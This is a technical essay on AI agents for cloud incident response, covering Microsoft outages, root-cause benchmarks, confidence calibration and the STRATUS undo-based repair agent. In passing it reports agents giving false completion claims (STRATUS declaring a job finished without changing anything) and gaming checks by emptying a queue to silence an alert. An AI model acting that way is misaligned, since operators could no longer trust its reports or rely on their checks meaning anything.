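The same assumptions have failed in other Microsoft outages. WSVN's *microsoft 365 services are coming back after major outage* describes an earlier one in which the company blamed a recent change and rolled it back, but successful connections did not increase and it had to look for other mitigations. On 1 June 2026, engineers had to switch a sign-in service to other infrastructure after a configuration change. European traffic was rising to its daily peak at the time, and the service did not have enough processing power and memory to handle the requests. That outage lasted four hours, according to Microsoft's *MO1329260*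 (2026). A drain that is harmless at midnight can cause an outage at nine in the morning, so an agent has to check for spare capacity before each drain.

Recovery can be slow even when the assumption behind a rollback is correct. On 29 October 2025, a faulty configuration change disrupted Microsoft 365 for eight hours and 20 minutes, based on the times in Microsoft's *MO1181369* (2025). The change was recent and reversible, but Boston University's *RESOLVED* (2025) explains that engineers reloaded the configuration and returned traffic gradually to avoid overloading services that were still recovering. A team that judged the rollback by its first ten minutes might have abandoned a repair that was working. Before acting, an agent therefore needs to predict what results a correct repair should produce and how soon they should appear.

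### The memos and the one-hour goal

On 24 November Reuters reported on internal memos in which Microsoft declared a "Code Red", its highest level of urgency for this kind of work. *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage* (Landymore, 2026) summarises the memos. Engineers trying to understand the failure exchanged more than 11,000 messages across 11 chats, an average of nearly eight a minute over the whole outage. The data they needed was scattered across internal tracking systems, and Amanda Silver, a Microsoft vice president, compared the conditions to a "fog of war". Lamanna said the outage had used up "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures", which implies an allowance of about two hours and 20 minutes a year.

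The outage was also expensive for others. Claims Journal, which reprinted the Reuters story as *Microsoft Declares 'Code Red' After Historic Outage, Internal Memos Show* (2026), put insured losses at $100 million to $700 million, or $70,000 to $490,000 a minute, not counting any uninsured losses.

Microsoft now aims to resolve global incidents within an hour, partly by using more AI agents to help engineers sort through data and diagnose faults. According to *Microsoft declared a "code red." Here's what that actually means* (Castro, 2026), the company also plans to contain failures faster and give engineers a clearer view of them. Microsoft says neither an attack nor AI agents caused the outage.

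Agents suit the diagnostic part of this plan. An agent can query many tracking systems at once, and it doesn't have to follow 11 chats to find out what a colleague has already ruled out. But faster diagnosis alone couldn't have met the one-hour goal in November. Recovery still took almost nine hours after engineers knew what to revert. With an earlier start, fewer servers would have been frozen and fewer messages waiting, so recovery would have been faster, but it probably still would have taken more than an hour. The gateways took up to two hours to reach their worst point. To finish within an hour, responders would have had to limit the failure while it was still spreading, when they could hardly have known about a defect from July.

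Meeting the goal therefore requires more mitigation before diagnosis, but the agents, at least as Reuters describes the plan, are there mainly to diagnose. They can still serve the goal if their first task is to identify the kind of failure. Checking whether restarted servers are failing again under load is much easier than finding the line of code that is holding the lock, and if the servers are failing again, that is enough reason to stop restarting them one by one.

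### When mitigating first saves time, and when it uses time up

Mitigating first works best when the fault is confined to one place or one recent change, and when the team has already built and practised a workaround. The April network fault met these conditions. The Exchange Online defect was old and present on gateways everywhere, and Office Watch reports that Exchange Online cannot switch to a different gateway because of its scale. The standard mitigations were therefore unlikely to work, and each attempt took some attention from people who could have been looking for the cause.

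Nobody could have known that at 16:20, so trying a restart was still reasonable. Repeating it is dangerous because each failure makes the next attempt less likely to work, as with the reboots in the data-centre example. One or two failed restarts provide useful evidence that the servers fail again as soon as traffic arrives.

The first restart should also leave one frozen server untouched. When most of the servers are already down, keeping one more out of service barely affects users, and a copy of its memory could show which parts of the program were waiting for the lock. An agent could examine that server in one session while it tests the restart in another. Restarting every server might save a few minutes, but it would destroy the best evidence of the real defect.

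Teams can also make the hidden assumption a condition of using the tool. Lightrun's example of a failing checkout offers a rollback only "if correlated" with a recent change. A stricter rule would require the agent to name the suspected change and the time it took effect before the rollback tool would run. On 12 November, an agent with that rule would have found no recent release that matched the start of the trouble, and could have moved on to the next option within a minute. The rule would have helped less in finding the July fix, which had run without trouble for so long that it no longer looked like a change.

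## How often language models find the root cause, and how well they know when they are wrong

An agent can apply an action threshold only if it knows how likely its diagnosis is to be right. Researchers estimate this with benchmarks, which are collections of failures whose causes they already know. In 2025 the best agents solved about one failure in nine on two of the main benchmarks. By late 2026 the best score on a successor to one of them was 56%. Even an agent with a high score needs confidence that matches its accuracy to judge how far to trust a particular diagnosis.

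### How a benchmark scores a diagnosis

Researchers build a benchmark either by breaking a test system on purpose (fault injection) or by collecting records of past failures. They give the agent the telemetry but not the cause, then compare its answer with the known cause.

*OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collects 335 failures from a telecom database, a bank and an online market, along with 68 GB of telemetry. For each question, the model gets a half-hour window, the number of failures that occurred, and a list of all possible components and reasons. It must identify the faulty component, the time the failure began, the reason for it, or some combination of these. An answer earns one point if every requested element is right and zero otherwise.

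An answer can be marked correct even when the diagnosis is wrong. In one of the bank's failures, an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet attributed the problem to packet loss on the server Tomcat01, but the recorded cause was network delay on that server. The agent's answer was marked correct because the task required only the component. That answer would be good enough for moving traffic off Tomcat01, but not for choosing how to repair its network.

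IBM's ITBench uses incidents in Kubernetes, a common system for running programs across many machines. The original version (Jha et al., *ITBench*, 2025) had 102 scenarios covering reliability, security and cost control. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, then worked with IBM on a version for current models, *ITBench-AA* (2026), which has 59 reliability tasks, 19 of them new and unpublished. The agent searches a saved snapshot of the incident for up to 100 turns and submits a list of the components it believes caused the failure. If it misses any true cause, it scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the share of its list that is correct. For example, if there are two true causes and the agent lists both plus two other components, it scores 50%.

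This rule stops an agent from scoring well by naming everything, but it also penalises some reasonable answers. Several models lost points for naming the program that injected the fault. That program is arguably the root cause under Zhao and colleagues' definition, since an operator could have switched it off.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

| Benchmark | Year | Agent or model | Score for diagnosis |
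|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA | 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.3% |
| OpenRCA | 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.9% |
| ITBench, reliability scenarios | 2025 | Agents using the leading models of the time | 11.4% |
| ITBench-AA | May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 47% |
| ITBench-AA | Late 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% |
| SREGym | May 2026 | Range across agents and models | 38.1% to 72.6% |
| OpenRCA 2.0 | June 2026 | Average of 11 models | 20.7% |

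The first OpenRCA scores were low. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 11.3% when it wrote programs to search the telemetry, and 5.4% when it read measurements that engineers had already selected as useful. Xu and colleagues broke down three models' results by difficulty, and none of the three solved any question that asked for component, time and reason together. The later figure of 34.9% comes from LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* leaderboard, which lists only one model.

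GPT-5.6 Sol leads the newest results in Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, followed by Step 5 Preview (55.6%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (52.5%). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used the fewest turns, about 13 per task, but isn't in the top three. In May, longer investigations didn't produce better answers. GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 and scored 30%, partly because models that investigated longer kept adding suspected causes. On OpenRCA, however, older models generally did better when they took more than ten steps. The length of an investigation is therefore a poor guide to whether its conclusion is right.

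Scores from different benchmarks aren't comparable, because the scoring rule alone can greatly change the result. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models on 500 failures. On average, the models named the exact set of faulty services in 20.7% of cases, but named at least one faulty service in 76.0%. Which figure matters depends on what a partial repair would achieve. If two services are broken, fixing one may restore some of the system's functions, or it may make no difference that customers notice.

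A benchmark score can also be lower than the probability that a repair will help. An agent that blames the wrong fault in the shop's 14:00 release would fail the benchmark, but rolling back that release would still end the outage.

### Right answers on thin evidence

Some correct diagnoses are close to lucky guesses. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) lists the evidence needed to establish each fault and checks whether the agent collected it. GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis on incomplete evidence in 33.1% of cases on one test system and 29.4% on another. Agents that did this often stopped investigating once they found an error message that usually accompanies a particular fault, without inspecting the faulty component. In about 5% of the cases the researchers audited, however, the agent had established the cause by another valid route.

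Fang and colleagues found a similar gap. Their models named at least one correct service in 76.0% of cases, but could trace how the fault travelled from that service to the users' symptoms in only 61.5%. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports that OpenRCA's own agent often leaves some telemetry files unopened and tends to choose the first anomaly it detects, which resembles anchoring.

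An agent that guesses the cause from a familiar error message will be wrong when a different fault produces the same message. This hardly matters if the repair is mild. Before an irreversible repair, operators could require the agent to support each step from the suspected cause to the symptom with a measurement. More evidence isn't always enough for a correct diagnosis, though. Qwen3-14B, a small model, collected all the required evidence and still gave a wrong diagnosis in 21.7% of cases on the first system and 18.1% on the second.

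### Following the dependency graph

Most agents choose their own route through an investigation, one query at a time, in a loop known as ReAct. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, January 2026) argues that this freedom is one reason agents miss causes. It reports that the best ReAct agent on ITBench's reliability incidents found about one in seven of the true causes in a single attempt (13.81% recall).

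In their analysis, the evidence was usually available but the agents never fetched it. Often the faulty component was connected to the one that raised the alert, and the agents didn't follow the connection. They also had to summarise large amounts of telemetry before they knew which details would matter, and lost some important ones. Early mistakes then persisted. When the researchers reordered the same information to run from the symptom towards the cause, success in the majority of runs rose by 14% to 70%, depending on the model.

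Their alternative, Explanations over Graphs (EoG), divides the work between a language model and an ordinary program. The program stores a graph of which components depend on which, and selects the next one to examine. It gives the model one component at a time, with its telemetry, recent changes and any messages from its neighbours. The model labels the component healthy, a symptom, an origin, or "defer" if the evidence is inconclusive. Whenever a label changes, the program sends messages to the component's neighbours, and the model re-examines them. The investigation ends when no messages are left or the budget runs out. EoG then reports every origin that no other origin explains.

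Jha and colleagues illustrate this with a flash sale. A website's front end calls a gateway, which calls a processing service, which calls a database. The sale brings in extra traffic, the database runs out of memory, and the gateway raises an alert. Working back from the alert, the model attributes the gateway's problem to the processing service, and the processing service's problem to the database. The database has a plain out-of-memory error, so it looks like the origin. An agent that stopped there would restart the database, and its memory would fill up again.

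In EoG, the model examines the database again, this time with its traffic figures. Requests are 30% above normal, so the model relabels the database as a symptom and the program notifies the processor. Traffic is also up 25% at the processor and 20% at the gateway. EoG traces the increase back to the front end, where the sale began.

The researchers compared EoG with free-running agents on 35 ITBench scenarios, with three runs per scenario. The table shows the recall each approach achieved in the majority of runs.

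| Model | Free-running agent | Program chooses the route, no messages | Full EoG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11.4% | 82.9% | 88.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.7% | 74.3% | 88.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6% | 77.1% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.3% | 85.7% | 94.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from making the search systematic. Passing beliefs between components adds another 6 to 14 points. Telling a free-running agent to follow the same procedure by itself made its results worse. GPT-5.1's recall in the majority of runs fell to 2.9% and Gemini 3 Flash's fell to zero, because the models lost track of the search.

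The paper's headline sevenfold gain is the average of four widely differing ratios based on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. The ratio is about 14 for GPT-OSS-120B, whose free-running version barely worked, and only 1.2 for Gemini 3 Flash. The 13.81% figure can't be the best free-running agent's result in this comparison, because Gemini's reached 74%. It probably refers to earlier published agents, so comparing it with EoG's 94% would credit the method with improvements that came from newer models. EoG's advantage may shrink further as models get better at organising their own searches.

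EoG's instructions also suit injected faults better than some real ones. They tell the model to rule out as the origin any component that hasn't changed, and to suspect changes made minutes before the alert. The Exchange Online defect had been on Microsoft's gateways for more than three months. An agent following these rules might well have blamed the missing capacity and the Teams traffic, both of which contributed, and left the defect in place.

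### Claude on Anthropic's own incidents

Palcuie, an engineer, describes the same strengths and weaknesses. Since about January 2026, Palcuie has often consulted Claude before opening Anthropic's monitoring dashboards.

On New Year's Eve 2025, requests to Claude Opus 4.5 began failing with server errors. Palcuie asked Claude to investigate. Within seconds it found a fault in the code that handles images, then noticed that the failing requests it sampled each contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending such requests. They belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 accounts created at nine a minute, and most of the others had never sent anything. Claude concluded this was fraud. Palcuie would have reported a bug to another team and stopped there.

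Claude does much worse with a fault that Anthropic sees fairly often. The servers that run a model keep intermediate results for text they have already processed in a store called a KV cache. If a cache is lost, the servers have to process many long prompts again, and the graph shows requests roughly doubling at the moment the errors begin. Every time Palcuie showed Claude such a graph, Claude diagnosed a rise in demand and recommended adding servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. A written note fixes this mistake, but Claude still confuses correlation with cause in other situations.

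Adding servers wouldn't repair the cache. Measuring the number of customer requests separately from server load would probably distinguish the two explanations. EoG might have made the same error, because its instructions advise the model to suspect a traffic surge when a component runs short of resources and nothing in it has changed, which is correct for the flash sale but not for the lost cache.

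This is one engineer's account, from a talk in March 2026, and models have improved since. It is still valuable because it covers real incidents that nobody had tidied up for a test. If Claude names a suspect release and rolling it back is easy, Palcuie would roll it back without waiting for certainty and see whether the errors fall.

### Measuring whether confidence is justified

The standard measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, a team sorts past diagnoses into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

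ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Here n_g is the number of diagnoses in group g and N is the total. Suppose the shop's agent has made 100 diagnoses.

| Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 32 | 80% | 15 points |
| 70% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 0 points |
| 40% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 20 points |

The ECE is 0.4 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 20, or 10 points. The agent's average confidence is 74% and its overall accuracy is 72%, so comparing only the averages would have hidden the miscalibration.

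ECE treats all gaps alike. The 20-point gap in the bottom row is harmless for the rollback, but the smaller gap in the top row would lead the agent to empty the order queue when it shouldn't.

With these records, the team can treat a stated confidence of 95% as 80%. The correction is rough, because 32 right answers out of 40 are consistent with a true accuracy of about 64% to 91%.

An agent can also have a perfect ECE and still be of little use. If it reports 72% confidence in every diagnosis and is right 72% of the time, its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't help separate correct diagnoses from wrong ones. A team therefore needs to check both that confidence matches accuracy and that accuracy rises with confidence.

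PACE-LM, a method that researchers tested in 2023 on Microsoft's cloud incidents, estimates confidence in two steps. It first finds similar past incidents and asks GPT-4 whether they contain enough evidence to judge the new one. It then asks GPT-4 to rate the proposed root cause using those incidents. A calculation fitted to incidents with known causes turns the two ratings into a probability. The researchers found that this improved calibration for diagnoses from several models. The first step matters more for an agent that may act, because it is meant to give a plausible diagnosis of an unfamiliar incident a lower score than an equally plausible diagnosis of a familiar one.

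An easier signal to get is whether repeated runs agree. In Jha and colleagues' test, free-running Gemini 3 Flash was right at least once in 31 of the 35 scenarios, in most runs in 26, and in all three runs in 18. An agent that acted only when all three runs agreed would have acted correctly in those 18. It might also have acted wrongly in up to four others, where every run was wrong and all three could have given the same wrong answer. Unanimous diagnoses were therefore right between 82% and 100% of the time. That is easily enough for the rollback. Even 18 correct diagnoses out of 18 would not be enough for the queue, because its threshold requires 31 in a row.

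### Letting the agent decline to answer

Calibration is useful mainly because it lets an agent abstain, or withhold a diagnosis, when its confidence is low. Meta described such a system in 2024. When an investigation opens, ordinary search rules narrow thousands of recent code changes to a few hundred. A version of the language model Llama 2, trained for the task, then compares the changes in small groups and keeps the likeliest until five remain. In tests on past investigations, the responsible change was among those five 42% of the time. Meta's engineers worried that wrong suggestions would mislead people, so they chose to suppress low-confidence answers, accepting fewer answers in return for better ones.

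Suppose such a system diagnoses 100 incidents and gets 42 right. If it withholds its 40 least confident answers, and 8 of those would have been right, it is right in 34 of the remaining 60, or about 57%. The engineers lose 8 correct answers but avoid 32 wrong ones. If its confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, withholding 40 answers would leave accuracy at about 42% and lose about 17 correct answers.

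Anthropic uses a simpler version for its post-incident reports. Palcuie's team tells Claude to insert a to-do for a human wherever it is uncertain, and treats a report as unfinished until someone has dealt with each one. EoG can also abstain. If a component's label keeps switching, the program fixes the label at "defer". If the search finds no origin, the system ranks the remaining candidates and warns the operator that the diagnosis is uncertain.

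With conformal prediction, a general statistical method, the agent returns a list of possible causes instead of just one. Suppose a team has 99 past incidents, and the true cause was among the agent's first four suggestions in 90 of them. If future incidents resemble those, a list of four will contain the true cause at least 90% of the time. When one safe repair would fix everything on the list, the agent can act without knowing which cause is the real one. When the causes need different repairs, the agent can use the list to see which causes a further check has to distinguish.

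OpenRCA and ITBench-AA give zero for both a wrong answer and no answer, so the best policy is always to guess, and agents gain nothing by recognizing when they are likely to be wrong. EoG follows this policy, with a final instruction to make the most educated guess if the model has found no origin. A better rule for an agent that acts would give one point for each right answer and subtract C/B, the harm from a mistake divided by the gain from a success, for each wrong one. With the rollback's figures, an agent that is right 56 times in 100 loses 0.2 points per error and scores 47. With the queue's figures, the same agent loses 9.8 points per error and scores −375, while an agent that declined every time would score zero.

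### When errors gather in the worst incidents

An accurate average can still mislead. Suppose the shop's agent is right in 80 of 100 incidents, a correct repair always saves 25 minutes, and a wrong one wastes 68 minutes on average. The threshold for acting is 68/93, or 73%, so the agent should apparently act every time, saving an average of 6 minutes per incident.

Now suppose that 80 of those incidents are familiar and the agent is right in 76 of them, while the other 20 are new and severe and it is right in only 4. A mistake wastes 25 minutes in a familiar incident and 240 in a severe one, which still averages 68 across all 100. Acting saves 22.5 minutes per familiar incident, or 1,800 in total, but loses 187 minutes per severe incident, or 3,740 in total. The agent therefore loses an average of 19 minutes per incident if it always acts, but would save an average of 18 if it escalated the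 20 severe ones. If it stated 80% confidence every time, its ECE would still be zero, because it is right in 80 of the 100 incidents.

There is some evidence that errors are more common in harder incidents. On OpenRCA, models did best on the telecom system, the simplest of the three, and Claude's quickest successes were mostly on failures that hadn't spread. When *SREGym* (2026), which runs live test systems and also scores repairs, added unrelated disturbances to its incidents, diagnosis became less accurate for every combination of agent and model. In several cases an agent found evidence of the real cause but disregarded it because it was unrelated to the disturbance the agent was investigating. Severe outages tend to be large and noisy, so these errors are probably more common in them, but the benchmarks' headline scores don't separate severe incidents from mild ones. Errors can also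 recur in a kind of incident that a team has seen many times, as with Palcuie's lost caches.

Benchmarks can't settle the question, partly because their designers leave out many of the hardest cases. Xu and colleagues began their final check with 412 failures and removed 77, nearly a fifth. They removed a failure if telemetry was missing, if three engineers couldn't find the cause in the telemetry, or if what the engineers found contradicted the label. An operations agent can't exclude such incidents. If Claude Opus 4.6 had failed on all 77, its score would have been 28% instead of 35%.

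Simultaneous causes are also easier to find on a benchmark than in an outage. OpenRCA gives the model the number of failures to look for, which a real alert never does.

Time pressure is also missing. ITBench-AA's snapshots don't change while the agent reads them. The benchmark limits the agent to 100 turns, but a diagnosis on the ninetieth turn scores as much as one on the tenth, and no queue grows in the meantime. Zhao and colleagues add that replaying real incidents gives a more realistic mix of faults but keeps the benefit of hindsight, because someone has already established that an incident happened and when.

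A team can look for the pattern in its own records by sorting its agent's past diagnoses by severity and by whether anything similar had happened before. Severe incidents are too rare for the agent's record to show that it meets a high threshold. At ten severe incidents a year, collecting 31 correct diagnoses in a row would take more than three years, and the team would probably have replaced the model several times by then. Because the record can't justify a risky repair in these incidents, the agent has to escalate or choose an action that would do little harm if it failed.

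## Undoing a repair that does not help: the STRATUS agent

If an agent can undo a failed repair, a wrong diagnosis should do little harm, and the agent can try something else. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built STRATUS, a repair agent for cloud systems, around this idea. In one test it repaired 9 of 13 faults with undo and 3 without it. That is a good argument for acting on weak evidence, provided undo restores everything that matters and the agent can tell when to use it.

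### The rule: never leave the system worse

STRATUS divides the work among four agents that use the same language model. One detects failures, one diagnoses them, one carries out repairs and one undoes them. An ordinary program decides which agent runs next, and only the repair and undo agents may change the system.

Its safety rule is called transactional no-regression. In databases, a transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or all get cancelled. STRATUS treats each attempted repair in the same way:

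1. It records the state of the system.
2. The repair agent runs a plan of at most 20 commands.
3. STRATUS measures how severe the failure is now, using the formula severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service targets + w₃ × unhealthy machines. The weights are positive numbers, and a complete crash counts as infinitely severe.
4. If severity is no higher than at the start, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise the undo agent restores the recorded state, and the repair agent tries another plan, with up to nine retries.

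In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the agent moves programs off a faulty machine. Severity rises from 12 to 18 during the move and then falls to 9, so STRATUS keeps the change. In another, the agent installs a bad version of a program and severity rises from 15 to 30, so STRATUS undoes the change, which returns severity to 15. Many repairs make things worse before they make them better, and STRATUS allows for this by measuring severity only at the end.

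STRATUS keeps an attempt only if severity ends no higher than it began, and otherwise undoes it, which returns severity to its value before the attempt. By induction, severity never ends above its starting value, however many attempts STRATUS makes. This guarantee does not cover severity during an attempt, which customers also experience. With the bad version, the failure became twice as severe before the undo reversed the increase.

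### What the guarantee assumes

Chen and colleagues assume that only one agent changes the system at a time, that undo restores the recorded state exactly, and that no attempt runs more than a fixed number of commands. A lock enforces the first assumption, and a counter enforces the third.

Undoing a change exactly is much harder. Kubernetes makes it easier because engineers declare what they want, such as three copies of the payment program, instead of starting and stopping programs directly. Kubernetes then adjusts the system until it matches, so undoing a change often means restoring the old declaration. STRATUS keeps its changes in a stack and reverses the latest first. It refuses some destructive commands, such as deleting a whole group of programs and their settings, and makes others reversible, for example by moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

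Chen and colleagues concede that perfect undo isn't practical for an application's own data or for effects outside the system. STRATUS also allows restarts, which strictly speaking break the assumption of perfect undo, because no declaration can restore what the program held in memory.

The proof also needs an unlisted assumption that the system changes only when an agent changes it. In a real outage, queues grow and new faults arrive while the agent is reading logs. The rule may therefore undo a good repair because something unrelated broke during the attempt, or keep a bad one because something unrelated recovered.

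### One fault, two attempts

Chen and colleagues published a full record of one repair. Someone had reinstalled a hotel-booking application without its storage classes, the settings that specify what kind of disk Kubernetes gives each database. The databases couldn't start, and all 117 test requests failed.

The agent first suspects Consul, the directory that the programs use to find one another, because a log shows refused connections to it. But Consul turns out to be running. The agent declares the job finished without having changed anything, and an automatic check rejects the claim. The agent then traces the errors to a database that is waiting for a disk, and finds that the storage class the database needs doesn't exist.

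That diagnosis is right, but when the agent creates the missing class, it specifies disks from Amazon's cloud, which the test system doesn't use. The database keeps waiting, and the attempt fails.

The undo agent now deletes the faulty storage class. Without this deletion, a corrected version with the same name would have produced an error, because Kubernetes doesn't let anyone change the disk supplier of an existing class.

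On the second attempt, the agent still partly attributes the failure to Consul and restarts it, although Consul was healthy. It then lists the existing storage classes, finds which supplier they use, and creates all six missing classes correctly. When the agent last looks, three of the six databases are still waiting and several programs keep crashing. The automatic check waits five minutes, and then all 117 requests succeed.

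Checking immediately after the last command could have led STRATUS to undo a correct repair. The published rule would probably have kept the faulty storage class, since it made nothing worse. In practice, STRATUS undid that change because the application was still broken, and this stricter test allowed the second attempt.

### Tests with and without undo

AIOpsLab is an open-source test framework from Microsoft Research. *RIVA* (2026) says that AIOpsLab deploys applications made of many small services, injects faults, generates traffic and supplies telemetry. Its tasks are to detect, locate, diagnose and repair failures. Chen and colleagues used its 13 repair problems and 18 from ITBench. All the agents in the table ran on GPT-4o, and the times and costs are averages per problem.

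| Benchmark | Agent | Repaired | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | ReAct | 23% | 46 seconds | $0.11 |
| AIOpsLab | Flash | 38% | 2.6 minutes | $0.15 |
| AIOpsLab | The benchmark's own agent | 46% | 3.7 minutes | $0.21 |
| AIOpsLab | STRATUS | 69% | 13.5 minutes | $0.88 |
| AIOpsLab | STRATUS, one attempt only | 15% | 1.2 minutes | $0.16 |
| AIOpsLab | STRATUS, retries without undo | 23% | 20 minutes | $0.93 |
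| ITBench | The benchmark's own agent | 9% | 4.2 minutes | Not given |
| ITBench | STRATUS | 50% | 29 minutes | $6.11 |
| ITBench | STRATUS, one attempt only | 11% | 4.5 minutes | $0.72 |
| ITBench | STRATUS, retries without undo | 50% | 29 minutes | $5.13 |

On AIOpsLab, extra time doesn't explain STRATUS's success. The version that retried without undo took half as long again, yet it repaired only one more fault than the version that tried once. Chen and colleagues explain that failed repairs make the system harder to fix, as the faulty storage class would have.

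Thirteen problems is a small sample, though. If undo made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large in about one experiment in 20. The 69% is also the best result from five settings of the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. The other four gave between 33% and 56%, still above the 23% without undo.

Undo made no difference on ITBench. In eight of the problems, restarting the failing programs was enough to clear the alerts, because the software that injected the fault didn't recognise the new copies. *SREGym* points out that a simple loop of restarts would work in all eight without fixing any defect. Many of the agent's mistakes, such as naming a program version that didn't exist, were easy to notice and correct on the next try. An agent gains little from undo when its mistakes are this easy to correct.

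### Newer tests of repair

*SREGym* also tested STRATUS with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. This version repaired 78.5% of faults, the highest rate in the comparison. *SREGym* attributes the result to undo and retry, but this is uncertain because nobody ran this version without undo. Claude Code, a general coding agent using the same model, repaired 75.6%. When the testers added unrelated disturbances, Claude Code repaired 76.3%, but STRATUS's rate fell to 61.1%, possibly because the disturbances made good repairs look bad.

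The same test provides some of the best evidence for acting on an uncertain diagnosis. Without disturbances, STRATUS repaired 89% of the faults it had diagnosed correctly and 62% of those it had misdiagnosed. The misdiagnosed faults took an average of 3.8 attempts, compared with 1.9 for the others, but no customers were waiting during the extra attempts.

The meaning of a repair rate depends on what the benchmark counts as a repair. According to *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), AIOpsLab passes a repair if every service is up afterwards, and ITBench passes it if the alert clears. The paper's own benchmark of 20 tasks is stricter. It keeps traffic running for three minutes after the agent finishes, then restarts the service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the data is intact and that the agent changed nothing it shouldn't have. An agent that empties a queue to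 silence an alert fails. The best configuration passed 64.3% of the time.

Fu and colleagues also cite an experiment called R2Act, in which 39.5% to 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid repair. So an agent may need to undo a repair even when its diagnosis is right, as happened with the hotel application.

Most benchmarks give the agent one incident at a time. In *SRE-Marathon*, by Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), about 60 faults arrive within an hour, roughly six are active at once, and each lasts between 4 and 12 minutes. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, mostly for grouping alerts and locating faults. The agents almost never finished a repair while the fault was still active. STRATUS's average of 13.5 minutes on AIOpsLab would be too slow for any of these faults. With a new fault arriving about every minute, a change in severity is also weak evidence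 of whether the agent's latest repair worked.

The idea of letting agents undo their actions has spread faster than the evidence from live services. IBM Research's *Teams of agents can take the headaches* (2025) mentions an "undo button" that its researchers built for agents. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) says current practices for agent applications include rules that allow rollback, but finds that the evidence comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

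### What undo can and cannot restore

Undo for system operators is much older than language models. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built an e-mail service that logged every user action before it reached the system. After a mistake, the operator could rewind all the stored data, make a repair, and replay the log, so that users kept the messages they had sent and received since. If the replay contradicted something a user had already seen, the system tried to compensate. The prototype slowed the service only slightly and could store days or weeks of logs on one disk.

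STRATUS restores an earlier state but doesn't replay the changes made since. This is fine for most settings, because restoring an old declaration leaves customers' orders alone, but it can lose changes to data that people keep editing. In *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), an agent edited a file, someone else edited it afterwards, and restoring the saved copy erased the later edit in all eight trials. Undoing the creation of a database table by deleting it also deleted a row that someone had since added. In both cases the system looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a simple comparison of the two states would not have revealed the loss.

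The table sets out what undo involves for seven common actions. The times are rough and vary a great deal between systems.

| Action | How to undo it | Time to undo | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting traffic to another site | Send it back | Seconds to minutes | Requests that failed at the new site, and customers' interrupted sessions |
| Restarting a process | No real undo, only waiting for it to start | Seconds to minutes | Requests in progress, and the evidence in its memory |
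| Clearing a cache | Let it refill | Minutes to hours | Speed while it refills, and any bad entries that would have explained the fault |
| Rolling back code | Reinstall the newer version | Minutes | Nothing in the code, but payments and messages that the old version sent remain sent |
| Failing over a database (making a standby copy the main one) | Copy recent changes back, then switch again | Minutes to hours | Orders that had not yet reached the standby |
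| Changing a data format | Convert the data back, or restore a backup and re-enter later changes | Hours | Details that the conversion discarded |
| Deleting data | Restore a backup | Minutes to days, or never | Everything written since the backup |

The time in the third column is part of the harm from a mistake, so slow undo raises the action threshold.

None of these methods can recall a confirmation e-mail or a card payment. The shop can only compensate for the mistake by sending a correction or a refund. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes an interface that labels such effects before a user starts a rollback, so that the user doesn't assume everything can be reversed. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, reports that rollback is their rarest capability and that undoing effects on the outside world is rarer still.

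Waghmare and Sufi turn these distinctions into a five-level scale with a policy for each level. An agent may act freely if an action changes nothing. If it can restore the earlier state exactly, it may act and then notify someone. If it can only compensate, it needs approval or a budget agreed in advance. If recovery would need a person, it must ask every time, and it must never take an irreversible action on its own. (Researchers have also trained an agent to estimate reversibility instead of looking it up.)

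In their draft list, they rate 536 tools that agents use. Of the 203 that change something, they rate only 31 as exactly restorable and 115 as irreversible. Even these ratings may be optimistic. With an AI's help, Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools, including all 31 rated exactly restorable, and gave that rating to only two. One reviewer approving an AI's suggestions isn't an independent test, but Sufi rated 67 tools as less reversible than they were on the list and only six as more reversible.

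The ratings also depend on circumstances. The usual way to undo a saved change in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, worked in ordinary cases but lost the record of an unfinished merge. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that an undo command isn't enough to justify letting an agent act alone.

### When a reversible action still needs confidence

The shop's rollback was worth trying even though the diagnosis was probably wrong, because a mistake would waste only a few minutes. This reasoning holds only if the agent notices the harm, can reverse it, and has time to spare.

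Some harm appears only after the agent has stopped checking. Suppose an agent frees memory by halving the number of connections the shop's database accepts. At midnight the alert clears, severity falls and the rule keeps the change. At the next daily peak, the database reaches its new limit and the shop turns customers away. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that side effects too mild to trigger an alert can build up unnoticed. By the time someone finds them, other people may have made changes that undoing the repair would erase. Restarting the service after each repair, as Incident-Arena does, would catch some of these problems but not the low connection limit. A team could keep the recorded state for longer and check again at the next peak.

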